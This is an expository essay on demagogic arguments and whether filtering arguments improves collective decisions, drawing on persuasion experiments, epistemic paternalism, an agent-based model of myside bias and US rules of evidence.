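Bayes' rule can show why responding to this signal might be reasonable. To use invented figures, suppose residents think there is a 0.5 probability that a candidate is really on their side. Suppose 40 per cent of loyal candidates would insult the engineer in public, but only 10 per cent of opportunists would, because they hope to work with her later. The insult then has a likelihood ratio of 4 as evidence of loyalty, so the residents' probability should rise to 0.8. Its likelihood ratio as evidence about the bridge is still 1, so it gives them no reason to change their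 beliefs about the bridge.

Hahl and colleagues tested their theory in two online experiments in 2017, with 424 and 400 participants. They told participants that their taste in paintings revealed one of two personality types, but assigned the types at random. Participants then read about a student election between a candidate of each type, one who supported a campus ban on alcohol and one who opposed it.

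In the honest version, the opponent of the ban correctly said that the research behind it had not been published in a peer-reviewed journal. In the dishonest version, participants had learned that the research had been published in such a journal, but he still said it had not, and he added a sexist attack on the two professors who did the research.

The researchers also varied whether his group had a grievance. In the first experiment, where his group were outsiders, some participants read that the rival candidate had ignored a student's request for help with financial aid and that student presidents made connections useful for their careers. Others read that the rival had gone out of his way to help. In the second experiment, the opponent of the ban belonged to the established group, and the college either favoured newcomers over its traditions or defended those traditions.

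The table shows how authentic the candidate seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7, to participants who shared his personality type. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| Candidate's group | Honest version | Lying version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with a grievance | 3.68 | 5.61 | +1.93 |
| Outsiders without a grievance | 4.46 | 3.46 | −1.00 |
| Established group with a grievance | 4.71 | 5.22 | +0.51 |
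| Established group without a grievance | 4.72 | 3.68 | −1.04 |

Lying made the candidate seem more authentic only when his group had a grievance, and never to participants of the other type. In the first experiment, aggrieved participants also rated the liar as slightly less considerate than the honest candidate (3.07 against 3.36), so they were not excusing everything he did. Men and women responded similarly, as did Trump and Hillary Clinton voters, although these comparisons had fewer than 30 people per group.

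The effect was much larger in the first experiment than in the second, partly because the grievance made the honest outsider seem less authentic. The dishonest version also combined a lie with an insult. In the first experiment, each alone made the candidate seem more authentic to the aggrieved group, but less so than both together. More importantly for the study of argument, the published results concern approval of the speaker, which is what a demagogic audience gives, and do not show whether participants believed his claim about the research or changed their minds about alcohol.

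Hahl and colleagues also surveyed 402 Americans eight days after the 2016 election. The participants read Trump's claim that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to harm American manufacturing, and were told it was definitely false. Among his voters, 69 per cent rated the claim highly false and 5 per cent highly true, yet 62 per cent rated Trump highly authentic. Those who saw the claim as a challenge to the elite were more likely to consider him authentic (r = .36). But some participants may have called the claim false only because the researchers had just said so, and people who already admired Trump may have looked for a flattering explanation for the claim.

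Later work by the same group supports part of this account, although it does not replicate the experiments. *When Truth Trumps Facts* (Kim, Hahl and colleagues, 2024) reports online surveys in which American voters of both parties gave moral reasons for defending politicians' false statements. One Democrat surveyed defended a false statement by Joe Biden about COVID-19 vaccination because a leader sometimes needs to "send the right message". According to Civil Beat's *Why voters often defend political misinformation* (2024), voters cared more about "moral truth" when judging a politician they liked and more about strict accuracy when judging one they disliked. The samples were not nationally representative and the method of measuring these justifications was new, but the surveys suggest that voters can respond to a false claim without being fooled by it.

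### Blaming politicians and blaming immigrants

An audience with a grievance may reward a speaker who attacks its enemies, but this does not necessarily make the rest of the message more convincing. *The effects of populism as a social identity frame on persuasion* (Bos, Schemer and colleagues, 2020) tested this with about 7,300 participants in 14 European countries and Israel.

Every participant read an invented news item predicting that people's money would buy less in future. A neutral version gave only facts and arguments. Three other versions described the country's people as hard-working victims and blamed politicians, immigrants or both. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the economy would decline and that policy needed to change. They also said how willing they were to share the article, discuss it with a friend or sign a petition.

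The table compares each version with the neutral one. The last row is calculated from the published estimates.

| Whom the article blamed | Change in agreement | Change in willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | +0.15 points | +0.04 points |
| Immigrants | −0.05 points | −0.31 points |
| Both | −0.04 points | −0.13 points |

Blaming politicians made the message slightly more persuasive, by 0.15 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect was only 0.08 points when averaged over articles that did and did not also blame immigrants. Blaming immigrants reduced agreement by 0.12 points, averaged over articles that did and did not blame politicians, and reduced willingness to act by twice as much. Adding a second group to blame did not strengthen the message.

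Blaming politicians did make some people more willing to act, namely the quarter or so who agreed most strongly with statements such as "I never received what I in fact deserved." Their willingness rose by 0.11 to 0.19 points. This resembles the effect of grievance in the student election, although feeling deprived did not make people significantly more likely to be persuaded.

Bos and colleagues suggest that readers may have argued against the article because they found it far-fetched to blame immigrants for falling purchasing power, or that some may have hidden their agreement because they thought it socially unacceptable. The 18 per cent who placed themselves furthest to the right did not become less willing to act.

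The experiment has an important limitation as a test of demagogic argument. The researchers measured agreement that the economy would decline, which is a different question from who was to blame. An article could fail to convince people that prices will rise and still make them more hostile to immigrants. The estimated effect of blaming politicians on agreement also ranged across countries from −0.20 points in Germany to +0.23 in Spain. Participants read only one article, from a foundation they had never heard of, while a real demagogue may address loyal followers for years. Bos and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure could have much stronger effects, but they did not test this.

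In another analysis of a 15-country experiment, Hameleers, Schmuck and colleagues (2021) found that messages stressing the importance of ordinary people strengthened populist attitudes. A more recent preregistered experiment in the United States again found that populist rhetoric had limited power to persuade, but it made people somewhat more likely to vote, especially if they held populist attitudes and the candidate shared their policy preferences. In an experiment with 424 Americans, an uncivil, simplified style made political messages less persuasive.

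### Whether demagogues lead or follow

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that mass persuasion mostly fails, which is consistent with these small effects. People compare what they hear with what they already believe, and they usually need a good argument or a source they trust before they accept something that conflicts with it. Mercier thinks communication could not have evolved otherwise, because if listeners had believed everything, speakers would have exploited them until they no longer benefited from listening. A speaker addressing thousands of strangers has little chance to answer their doubts or earn their trust, so on Mercier's view successful demagogues mostly tell people what they already think.

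Cleon, often considered the first demagogue, shows the limits of such a speaker's power. He seemed powerful while the Athenian assembly was angry, but he could not sustain its anger. In 427 BC, the assembly voted to kill the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled, and sent a ship with the order. The next day, many citizens had second thoughts. According to Thucydides, Cleon told them that pity and the pleasure of clever arguments were dangerous to an empire. His opponent Diodotus replied that the killings would not serve Athens' interests, and he narrowly won.

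Research on more recent politics gives Mercier some support. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert (2018) studied Hitler's campaign speeches between 1927 and 1933 by comparing changes in the Nazi vote in places he visited with changes elsewhere. They found negligible effects, except in the presidential run-off of 1932, which followed a short and one-sided campaign. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. But opposing campaigns may cancel each other out in such elections, and most voters already know which party they prefer.

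Other evidence shows that mass persuasion sometimes works. Tianyi Wang (2021) found that Franklin Roosevelt did worse in the 1936 election in places more exposed to the broadcasts of Charles Coughlin, a radio priest who attacked him. Coughlin had built up a large and loyal audience, so Mercier could reply that his listeners already trusted him. The language models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested also changed people's opinions, but they could answer each person's doubts.

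Children may be easier to influence than adults. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found that, decades later, Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still more antisemitic than those born before or after them. This counts against the idea that propagandists can only repeat what people already believe. However, the Nazis controlled schools and youth organisations as well as the press, which few demagogues do before they take power.

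Demagogues can also change what people do without changing what they believe. Before the 2016 election, Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin asked Americans whether they would authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Fewer agreed when they thought others might learn of their choice. Telling participants that Trump was very likely to win their state removed this difference, apparently because it made their views seem more acceptable. Applause for the resident could have the same effect in the hall by showing people who privately resent outsiders how many others do too.

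Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in Nazi Germany, where radio propaganda was most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak. This supports Mercier's claim that demagogues depend on their audience's beliefs. The broadcasts still did harm, because they encouraged people who already hated Jews to denounce Jews. A demagogue who follows an audience can also choose which of its many grievances to talk about.

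### When listeners already want the conclusion

If Mercier is mostly right, removing a demagogic argument may change few votes. A councillor who wanted to keep the bridge open before the resident spoke, and who never believed that an engineer's origin affected her measurements, would vote the same way if the chair struck out the resident's remark. Similarly, when Briony Swire and colleagues (2017) corrected false statements by Trump, his supporters believed the statements less but were no less willing to vote for him.

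Removing the remark would matter more to a councillor who had taken it as evidence about the bridge, or who wanted to keep the bridge open but needed a reason to give in public. Similarly, the law-trained participants who wanted to grant asylum despite a fixed deadline may have needed legal arguments to justify doing so. Removing the remark would also matter to residents who had kept quiet about their dislike of outsiders until they heard the applause, but only if the chair stopped the speaker before the hall responded.

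## What an argument filter is and what it could correct

The chair of the invented town council could stop the resident as soon as he calls the engineer an outsider, or let him finish and then tell the councillors to ignore the remark. Both are argument filters, but they have different weaknesses.

### Kinds of filter

Exclusion keeps an argument away from the audience. The Areopagus did this when it banned litigants from speaking off the point, and a council could do it by having a clerk read all submissions and return those that have nothing to do with the bridge. An excluded argument cannot mislead the audience. But if the clerk returns a good argument by mistake, the councillors will not notice, because they never see it.

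An audience told to ignore an argument has already heard it. The councillors can judge for themselves whether the chair is right to dismiss the argument, but they also have to put it out of their minds, which may be harder than it seems.

Scoring grades each argument, and the decision-maker gives less weight to those with low grades. The councillors still see every argument, so they can overrule a grade that looks wrong. However, raters often disagree about how good an argument is.

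Structuring changes the order or form in which people hear the arguments. For example, the council could hear all the evidence about the bridge's condition before anyone discusses the cost of closing it. Jackson points out in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* that the order of evidence often affects people's conclusions, although it might make no difference to an ideally rational person. She cites work by Bansback and colleagues suggesting that patients make better decisions about treatment when they receive the most important information first. But whoever judges what is most important can influence the decision without removing any information.

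A duty to answer objections also removes no arguments. The resident could still call the engineer an outsider, but he would have to say what is wrong with her measurements before the council considered setting them aside. This works only if someone in the hall knows enough to raise the objection.

### Discrimination and suspicion

A filter improves the mix of arguments only if it blocks a larger share of the bad ones than of the good ones. Suppose residents send the council 100 good arguments and 100 bad ones. A suspicious clerk throws out 60 per cent of both kinds. A discriminating clerk can tell good arguments from bad fairly well. The table compares the two clerks, using invented figures.

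| | Good arguments passed | Good arguments blocked | Bad arguments passed | Bad arguments blocked | Good arguments as a share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clerk | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Suspicious clerk | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| Discriminating clerk | 90 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 69% |

Each clerk blocks 60 bad arguments, so a researcher who counted only the bad arguments blocked would think the clerks equally effective. The suspicious clerk gives the councillors less to read, but what they read is no better than before. If the engineer's report is the only good evidence about the cracks, the suspicious clerk will probably throw it out.

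Likelihood ratios express the same difference. A good argument is 90 / 40, or 2.25, times as likely as a bad one to get past the discriminating clerk. For the suspicious clerk the ratio is 1, so getting past him is no evidence of quality. Similarly, a listener who learns to doubt everything will believe fewer falsehoods but also fewer truths.

### The case for filtering

The case for using a filter rests on four premises:

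1. Audiences respond to features of arguments that have no bearing on whether the conclusion is true.
2. People can identify these features without first deciding the issue.
3. Whoever runs the filter applies the standard more evenly than the audience would.
4. The good arguments that the filter wrongly blocks cost less than the errors it prevents.

The conclusion is that the audience will decide better with the filter than without it. The premise about costs is close to this conclusion, and the other three premises are the main reasons to believe it.

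There is good evidence that audiences respond to irrelevant features, such as whether a surgeon quotes an operation's survival rate or its mortality rate.

In 1991, the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that such weaknesses can justify controlling what people hear. He called this epistemic paternalism, where "epistemic" means concerned with knowledge and belief. As *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* explains the term, somebody who controls communication substitutes their own judgment for the audience's to improve what the audience believes. Goldman's main example, as Pritchard (2013) describes it in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, is the American rules of evidence, which keep some information from jurors because it is likely to mislead them. Goldman compared the people who wrote these rules to parents who keep dangerous toys from children, and said the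 rules protect jurors from their own "folly".

In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij defends a general policy of this kind, arguing that we cannot rely on ourselves to improve our own thinking. *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority* (Croce 2018) sets out Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, under which a practice is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and is meant to improve their beliefs. One of Croce's examples is a health department that requires doctors to use statistical prediction models because doctors tend to overestimate their own ability.

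Ahlstrom-Vij sets two conditions for justifying such a practice. First, the available evidence must suggest that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the alternatives. Second, reasons of other kinds, such as moral ones, must not count against it. He admits that the second condition is sometimes too strict, because even a weak moral objection would rule out an interference that has very strong reasons in its favour. The first condition is also hard for a small council to meet, because it is unlikely to have statistics on how its hearings turn out. Croce would accept other strong reasons for expecting a benefit, such as a teacher's knowledge of her student.

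But filters need not be paternalistic. Jackson thinks that paternalism requires a lack of consent, although she leaves open what counts as consent. If the councillors voted last year to ban personal attacks from hearings, the chair who enforces the ban is doing what they asked. Courts are also an unusual example of paternalism because, as Pritchard notes, the filter mainly benefits the defendant rather than the juror. Jackson adds that a judge's motive is largely moral, since the judge wants to convict the guilty and free the innocent. This makes the court's filter easier to defend, because a juror who insists on hearing everything is risking somebody else's liberty.

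### Recognising a bad argument in advance

The councillors don't need to know whether the bridge is safe to see that the engineer's origin is irrelevant. A defendant's past crimes are a harder case, because they may be relevant to whether he committed this one. Judges exclude them partly because jurors may give them too much weight.

Suppose that a criminal record deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but jurors who hear about it treat the ratio as 5. They then overstate the odds of guilt by a factor of 3.3. If they never hear about the record, they in effect give it a ratio of 1 and understate the odds by a factor of 1.5. This is a smaller error, so the judge should exclude the record. But if jurors would treat the ratio as 2, they would overstate the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and the judge should let them hear about it. The judge therefore needs to know both how relevant the record is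 and how badly jurors would misjudge it.

Excluding relevant evidence also breaks a widely accepted rule. According to Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, most philosophers agree that people should base their beliefs on all their evidence and gather more when they can do so very easily. A judge who excludes the record makes the jury decide on only part of the available evidence. Excluding irrelevant material doesn't cause this problem, because a rational juror would ignore it anyway.

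Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift shows that a sensible standard can count against a true conclusion. In the early twentieth century, Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. His theory explained why their coastlines fit together and why similar plants and animals live on opposite sides of an ocean. But he had no plausible account of how continents could move through the seemingly hard ocean floor. Most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s, when they had new evidence from the sea floor.

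A journal editor who refused all papers on theories without a known mechanism would have blocked Wegener's arguments for continental drift. The editor could have defended this rule without claiming to know whether the continents had moved. The rule would have had some basis, because a theory that seems physically impossible should have a low prior.

It would have been a mistake to treat a reason for a low prior as a reason to ignore the evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a geologist gave continental drift a probability of 0.05 because it had no known mechanism, and that the similar plants and animals were six times as likely if drift had occurred as if it hadn't. She should have raised her probability to 0.24. She would still have thought the theory probably false, but it would have been worth investigating. If an editor had kept the evidence from her, her probability would have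 stayed at 0.05.

A filter for implausible conclusions would have blocked Wegener's argument about plants and animals, along with the evidence that could have made its conclusion more plausible, while a filter for irrelevant premises would have let the argument through. The assumption that people can identify bad features in advance is therefore much safer for irrelevance than for implausibility.

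### Who runs the filter

The clerk who screens submissions also lives in the town. He may cross the bridge every day and may find arguments for keeping it open more convincing than he should. A filter run by one biased person could be worse than a biased council, whose members at least differ from one another.

Goldman held that epistemic paternalism is justified only if there are grounds for thinking that whoever controls the information is an expert. Croce objects that being an expert is neither necessary nor sufficient. An expert's job is to answer the questions of a field, while a paternalist has to judge whether interfering will help particular people. The engineer knows more about bridges than anyone else in the hall, but she can't work out from this which remarks will mislead a councillor.

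Who runs the filter matters even more when it covers all public debate. Philosophers have mainly discussed whether epistemic paternalism is ever justified, but *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* (2022) focuses on the prospect of using it widely, as some people suggested doing against misinformation about Covid-19.

People also tend to apply standards to their opponents first. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that complaints about abusive language in debate would deserve more sympathy if anyone proposed to ban it for both sides. He thought critics of the prevailing opinion had to choose their words carefully to get a hearing, while its defenders could be as rude as they liked. Wegener's rivals could have applied their standards unevenly too. One rival theory held that the Earth's surface features formed as the planet cooled and shrank, but the discovery of radioactive materials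 inside the Earth suggested it might be warming up. A strict demand for a working mechanism would have counted against that theory as well as Wegener's.

A defender of filters can reply that the person who runs one only has to be less biased than the audience. The council can make this more likely by writing the rule before the dispute begins, when nobody knows which side it will help. Aristotle wanted laws to leave little for jurors to decide for a similar reason. Writing the rule in advance works best when the rule needs little interpretation. A five-minute limit on speeches leaves the chair less room to favour a side than a ban on "unreasonable" arguments.

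### What a filter costs

In the earlier example, the discriminating clerk blocks 60 bad arguments and 10 good ones. His work is worthwhile unless losing a good argument does more than six times as much harm as letting a bad one through. The suspicious clerk blocks as many good arguments as bad ones, so his work is worthwhile only if letting a bad argument through does more harm than losing a good one.

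Whether a filter helps also depends on what people submit. If 180 of the 200 arguments were good and 20 were bad, the discriminating clerk would block 18 good ones and 12 bad ones, with the same accuracy as before. He would then help only if letting a bad argument through did more than 1.5 times as much harm as losing a good one. A filter that helps at an abusive public meeting may therefore do more harm than good at a scientific conference.

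Bad arguments may also do less harm than you would expect from their number. An insult that changes nobody's vote may be worth blocking to protect the engineer, but blocking it doesn't prevent an error in the decision.

Mill argued that silencing an opinion does more harm than people think. The opinion may be true, and those who silence it are assuming they cannot be wrong. It may be mostly false but contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the opinion is entirely false, he thought, people who never hear the accepted view challenged hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it.

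This argument counts most strongly against exclusion. A council that scores arguments or makes speakers answer objections still lets everybody hear the bad arguments. Mill was also defending the freedom to express opinions in society, and a resident who may not insult the engineer at a hearing can still do so in a newspaper. But his point about forgotten reasons applies to the hearing. If the clerk returns every submission in which someone doubts the inspection method, the councillors may accept a correct report without being able to explain to an angry resident why it is correct.

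Joshi adds another drawback, which he calls an epistemic spillover. People use the same piece of evidence to form many beliefs, so withholding it to improve one of them may make others worse. Suppose the engineer once misread a gauge, and the chair hides this because he expects the councillors to overreact and reject a sound report. They may then decide correctly about the bridge, but they will trust the engineer too much when she inspects the school roof next year. Joshi concludes that paternalism is justified only when the person practising it has an exceptionally strong grasp of the evidence, which few people have. Excluding an irrelevant insult carries less of this risk, though it may still hide something useful about the person who made it.

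### Attack graphs

These benefits and drawbacks are hard to measure in a real debate, because nobody can rerun the debate without the filter. *An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues, 2024) uses a computer simulation instead. In an agent-based model, each simulated person, or agent, follows a few simple rules, and researchers observe what the group does. The agents in this model are scientists who argue about two rival theories.

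The researchers represented the debate with a method that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. They drew each argument as a point, and an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second. Their example is an imagined exchange between Wegener and Ernest Ingersoll, who believed that the continents had always been where they are:

- Argument *a* (Wegener): the continents fit together like a jigsaw, so they must have drifted apart.
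- Argument *b* (Ingersoll): the edges do not really match.
- Argument *c* (Wegener): erosion caused the differences.

The graph is *c* → *b* → *a*. To find the acceptable arguments, one first accepts those that nobody has attacked, here *c*. One then rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, here *b*. An argument becomes acceptable once all its attackers have been rejected, so *a* is acceptable. In a longer debate, one repeats these steps until nothing changes.

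This procedure does not take into account how strong an argument is. If Wegener had not thought of erosion, *b* would have defeated *a* even if *b* was a poor objection. Many weak, unanswered objections can therefore make a good theory look bad, and a filter could correct this kind of error.

But blocking a weak argument can help or harm the same conclusion, depending on the argument's place in the graph. If a filter removes *b*, nothing attacks *a*, so the audience accepts it. If it removes *c* instead, *b* goes unanswered and the audience rejects *a*. The erosion argument might be weak, but it was the only defence of Wegener's argument, so filtering it out would have led the audience to reject Wegener's argument.

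### The simulated debate

In the standard version of the model, ten scientists debate two theories, each with five central arguments. All the central arguments for a theory have the same strength, *S*, a number between 0 and 1 that the scientists cannot see. Each scientist has her own copy of the graph. She counts the acceptable central arguments for each theory and prefers the theory with more. If the numbers are equal, she keeps her current preference.

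In each round, every scientist picks a random argument she knows and looks for an objection to it. She finds one with probability 1 − *S*, and the objection's strength varies randomly around 1 − *S*, so strong arguments tend to attract fewer and weaker objections. Each colleague who knows the original argument adds the objection to his own graph with probability 0.5.

Without bias, this process works well. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations and counted each theory's supporters after 100 rounds. If *d* is the strength of the first theory minus the strength of the second, its average number of supporters is close to

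10 / (1 + e^(−9.3*d*))

When the theories are equally strong, the formula gives each five supporters out of ten. A lead of 0.1 gives the stronger theory about 7.2, and a lead of 0.5 gives it about 9.9.

Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues then added myside bias, which makes scientists worse at finding objections to arguments for their preferred theory and better at finding objections to arguments against it. If an argument has a strength of 0.5 and the bias is 0.3, a supporter's chance of finding an objection falls from 0.5 to 0.2, while an opponent's rises to 0.8.

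The group's starting opinions now affect the result. When nine of the ten scientists began by favouring a theory that was weaker by 0.2, that theory still had more supporters on average at the end. The researchers found that a biased group behaves much like an unbiased one that faces a different value of *d*. If neither theory's strength is too close to 0 or 1, their formula for this value simplifies to

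biased *d* = *d* + 2 × bias × (2*p* − 1)

where *p* is the share of scientists who start out favouring the first theory. With nine supporters out of ten and a bias of 0.3, the added term is 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48. A theory that is really 0.2 weaker then does as well as if it were 0.28 stronger. With five supporters out of ten, the added term is zero and the bias cancels out.

Biased groups were also less divided at the end than unbiased ones. Once all the scientists agreed, they were unlikely to produce enough objections to change anyone's mind, even if they had agreed on the weaker theory.

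### How much the filter corrected

The filter in the model is based on an idea from Hugo Mercier and Christophe Heintz, who suggested that scientists can limit the effects of myside bias by sharing standards for what counts as a good argument. Peer review is one way of enforcing such standards. When a scientist produces a new argument, the community discards it with probability

shBel × (1 − *S*)

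where shBel, short for "shared beliefs", is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strict the filter is. The author keeps a discarded argument in her own graph, but nobody else sees it.

At a shBel of 0.8, the community discards an argument of strength 0.2 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and an argument of strength 0.8 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Out of 100 arguments of each kind, 36 weak ones and 84 strong ones would get through, so the share of strong arguments would rise from 50 to 70 per cent. Even at the maximum shBel of 1, the filter would pass 20 of the 100 weak arguments and block 20 of the 100 strong ones.

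The filter only partly helped. When the bias was 0.5 and nine scientists began on the same side, a stricter filter brought the results closer to those of an unbiased group. But even with the filter at full strength, the starting majority affected which theory won. When the bias was 0.3, the filter made almost no difference. It also did little when the theories were close in strength, because the arguments on both sides were then about equally strong.

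Starting with an even split of opinion worked better. Except when the theories' strengths were close to 0 or 1, a biased group with no filter did as well as an unbiased group if it began with five supporters on each side.

The model's rules help explain this difference. Consider a scientist with a bias of 0.5 who prefers a theory of strength 0.3 to a rival of strength 0.8. In 100 attempts to find objections to the rival's central arguments, she will succeed about 70 times, compared with 20 if she were unbiased. Most of these objections are weak, and a filter at full strength would discard about 80 per cent of them. In 100 attempts to find objections to her own theory, she will succeed about 20 times instead of 70. The filter cannot restore the 50 objections she missed. A colleague who favours the rival theory would find them, so a balanced group corrects this error.

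Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe a committee of planners choosing between two stadium designs, if one design is objectively better. If nine of ten councillors want to keep the bridge open, then according to the model, recruiting people to look for faults in the majority's case would help more than screening out weak arguments. The researchers leave open what incentives would produce an even split, which a council cannot easily arrange when voters have elected nine members who agree.

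### Two assumptions behind the result

The simulated scientists are biased when they produce arguments but not when they judge them. The researchers designed them this way to test Mercier's view that people are lazy and partial when they make arguments but fairly good at evaluating other people's. Deans-Browne and Singmann's participants, however, rated arguments higher when they agreed with the conclusion. If real scientists do the same, a filter may pass a strong argument to colleagues who disagree with its conclusion and so give it too little weight.

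Other modellers build bias into how people judge arguments. In *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, Banisch and Shamon (2022) calibrate such a model using experiments on how arguments change opinions. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues report that most models of this kind produce more polarisation, whereas theirs produced less. They expect that a starting majority might matter even more if the scientists in their model were more stubborn. But biased judging does not always harm a group. They cite simulations by Gabriel and O'Connor in which a moderate bias in weighing evidence helped scientists reach an accurate consensus more often.

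The other assumption, which favours the filter, is that the community discards arguments according to their true strength, although no individual scientist can see it. Real editors and clerks have to estimate that strength, and their estimates may depend on which side they are on.

Suppose we change the discard rule slightly, so that a clerk overrates arguments for his own side by 0.3 and underrates arguments for the other side by 0.3, a case Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues did not test. A weak argument for his side, with a true strength of 0.2, and a strong argument for the other side, with a true strength of 0.8, then both look to him like 0.5. At a shBel of 0.8, he discards each with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, even though he can still tell good arguments from bad ones within each side.

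Some people who control information mean to mislead. Schöppl, in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, simulated networks of scientists in which an industry filtered its private research and released only the misleading results. The simulations suggested that this could plausibly threaten collective deliberation, even under highly optimistic assumptions about everything else. The scientists' standards for good arguments may not protect them, because each released result can be accurate and relevant while the results that would have corrected it never enter the debate.

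## Filtering out irrelevant arguments and evidence

A ban on irrelevant material is easier to apply fairly than a ban on weak arguments, because people can usually recognise irrelevance without first deciding the issue. But it would not stop an industry from publishing only its misleading results, because each of those results is relevant. Courts have enforced such bans since the Areopagus in ancient Athens, so most experiments on the subject use judges, or ordinary people playing jurors.

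### Where the law draws the line

Evidence is irrelevant to a claim if its likelihood ratio is 1. Very little evidence has a ratio of exactly 1, so a court has to decide how close to 1 the ratio must be for evidence to count as irrelevant. The US Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in federal courts and which most states have used as a model, set a very low threshold for relevance. Rule 401 counts evidence as relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, so a ratio of 1.01 would be enough. Rule 402 excludes evidence that fails this test.

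Under the text in Justia's *Rule 403*, a court may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweigh its "probative value", which is the support it gives. Strong evidence always hurts one side, so prejudice counts only if it is unfair. The UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time [Rule 403]* (2021), a guide to North Carolina's version of the rule, calls evidence unfairly prejudicial if it is too likely to make jurors decide for a bad reason, such as anger, fear or pity. According to an official note quoted in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2022), courts must sometimes exclude evidence "of unquestioned relevance".

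Suppose a man on trial for burglary has an earlier burglary conviction. The conviction is relevant, because convicted burglars are more likely than other people to commit a burglary. But even jurors who do not exaggerate its weight may convict on weaker evidence than usual, because they mind less about wrongly convicting a man with a record. Rule 404 therefore forbids prosecutors from using an earlier crime to show that the defendant is the kind of person who would commit this one. They may use it for other purposes, such as identifying him when the burglar cut the same unusual hole in a window both times.

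The Supreme Court applied Rule 403 to evidence of a past conviction in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). Johnny Lynn Old Chief was charged with possessing a gun after being convicted of a serious crime, so the prosecution had to prove the earlier conviction. He offered to admit it, but the prosecution insisted on telling the jury that it was for an assault that caused serious injury. The Court held that the trial judge should have made the prosecution accept the admission, which proved the same fact without the risk of unfairly prejudicing the jury. The value of a piece of evidence therefore depends partly on what else could prove the same fact.

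A general form of the earlier calculation about criminal records connects the ban on irrelevant evidence with the balancing test in Rule 403. Let *r* be the likelihood ratio that an item deserves and *j* the larger ratio that jurors would give it. Hearing the item makes them overstate the odds by a factor of *j* / *r*, and excluding it makes them understate the odds by a factor of *r*, so exclusion causes the smaller error when

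*j* > *r*²

For irrelevant evidence *r* is 1, so the judge should exclude it if jurors would give it any weight. A criminal record that deserves a ratio of 1.5 should be excluded only if jurors would give it a ratio above 2.25. For an inspection report that deserves 6, the threshold is 36, so excluding it makes sense only if jurors would greatly overrate it. Rule 403 favours admission even more, since it requires the danger to outweigh the value substantially. However, the calculation treats both errors as equally bad, while most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

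*Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2008) gives an economic reason to exclude relevant evidence even if jurors do not exaggerate its importance. In its model, examining evidence takes effort, so a judge may exclude a mildly informative item to have jurors spend their effort on a more informative one. The case for excluding irrelevant material would be stronger still, since jurors would learn nothing useful from examining it.

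### The dilution effect

Irrelevant details may also affect people who don't consider them important. In 1981, the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley reported that such details weaken the influence of informative ones. They called this the dilution effect. In a typical test, people predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studies each week. Those who also learn how many siblings he has tend to make less extreme predictions.

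One possible explanation is that people average the likelihood ratios of pieces of evidence when they should multiply them. The engineer's report has a ratio of 6, which should move the council from 0.30 to 0.72. Suppose she also mentions that she drove to the bridge in a blue van, which has a ratio of 1. Multiplying 6 by 1 leaves the council at 0.72. A councillor who averaged the two ratios (here using the geometric mean, √6, or about 2.45) would end up at only 0.51. Mentioning the van would halve the effect of her report, even though nobody thinks the van is relevant to the cracks.

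Dilution pulls judgements back towards the middle, so it hurts whichever side has the stronger evidence, whereas prejudice pushes a verdict in a particular direction. A resident who wanted to weaken the engineer's report could ask her a dozen friendly questions about her journey. The engineer could also weaken the report herself by padding it.

Researchers have found similar effects outside the prediction of grades. Meyvis (2002) argued that obviously irrelevant information about a product may weaken consumers' belief that it will deliver the benefit they want. *The moral dilution effect* (2025) reports four studies in which a total of 2,535 participants judged people described as morally good or bad. Irrelevant details made both kinds of judgement less extreme, and the effect was more robust for bad people. A defence lawyer who describes his client's hobbies may therefore soften judgements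 of the client even if the hobbies are not admirable.

Another explanation, besides averaging, is that people normally expect a speaker to mention only what matters. If an experimenter tells them how many sisters a student has, they may reasonably assume that the number is relevant to his grades. On this account, participants err by trusting the experimenter too much rather than by combining evidence badly. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* describes a test in which people judged a product from good or bad information about it. Adding irrelevant information diluted the effect of the good or bad information, but not when participants had reason to doubt that the ordinary rules of conversation applied.

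If the conversational account is right, the effect of irrelevant details depends heavily on the setting. Jurors know that a judge screens the evidence, so they may assume that any detail they hear is relevant. A filter that lets irrelevant details through could therefore be worse than no filter. The residents at an open meeting, where anyone may say anything, have less reason to assume that every remark is relevant.

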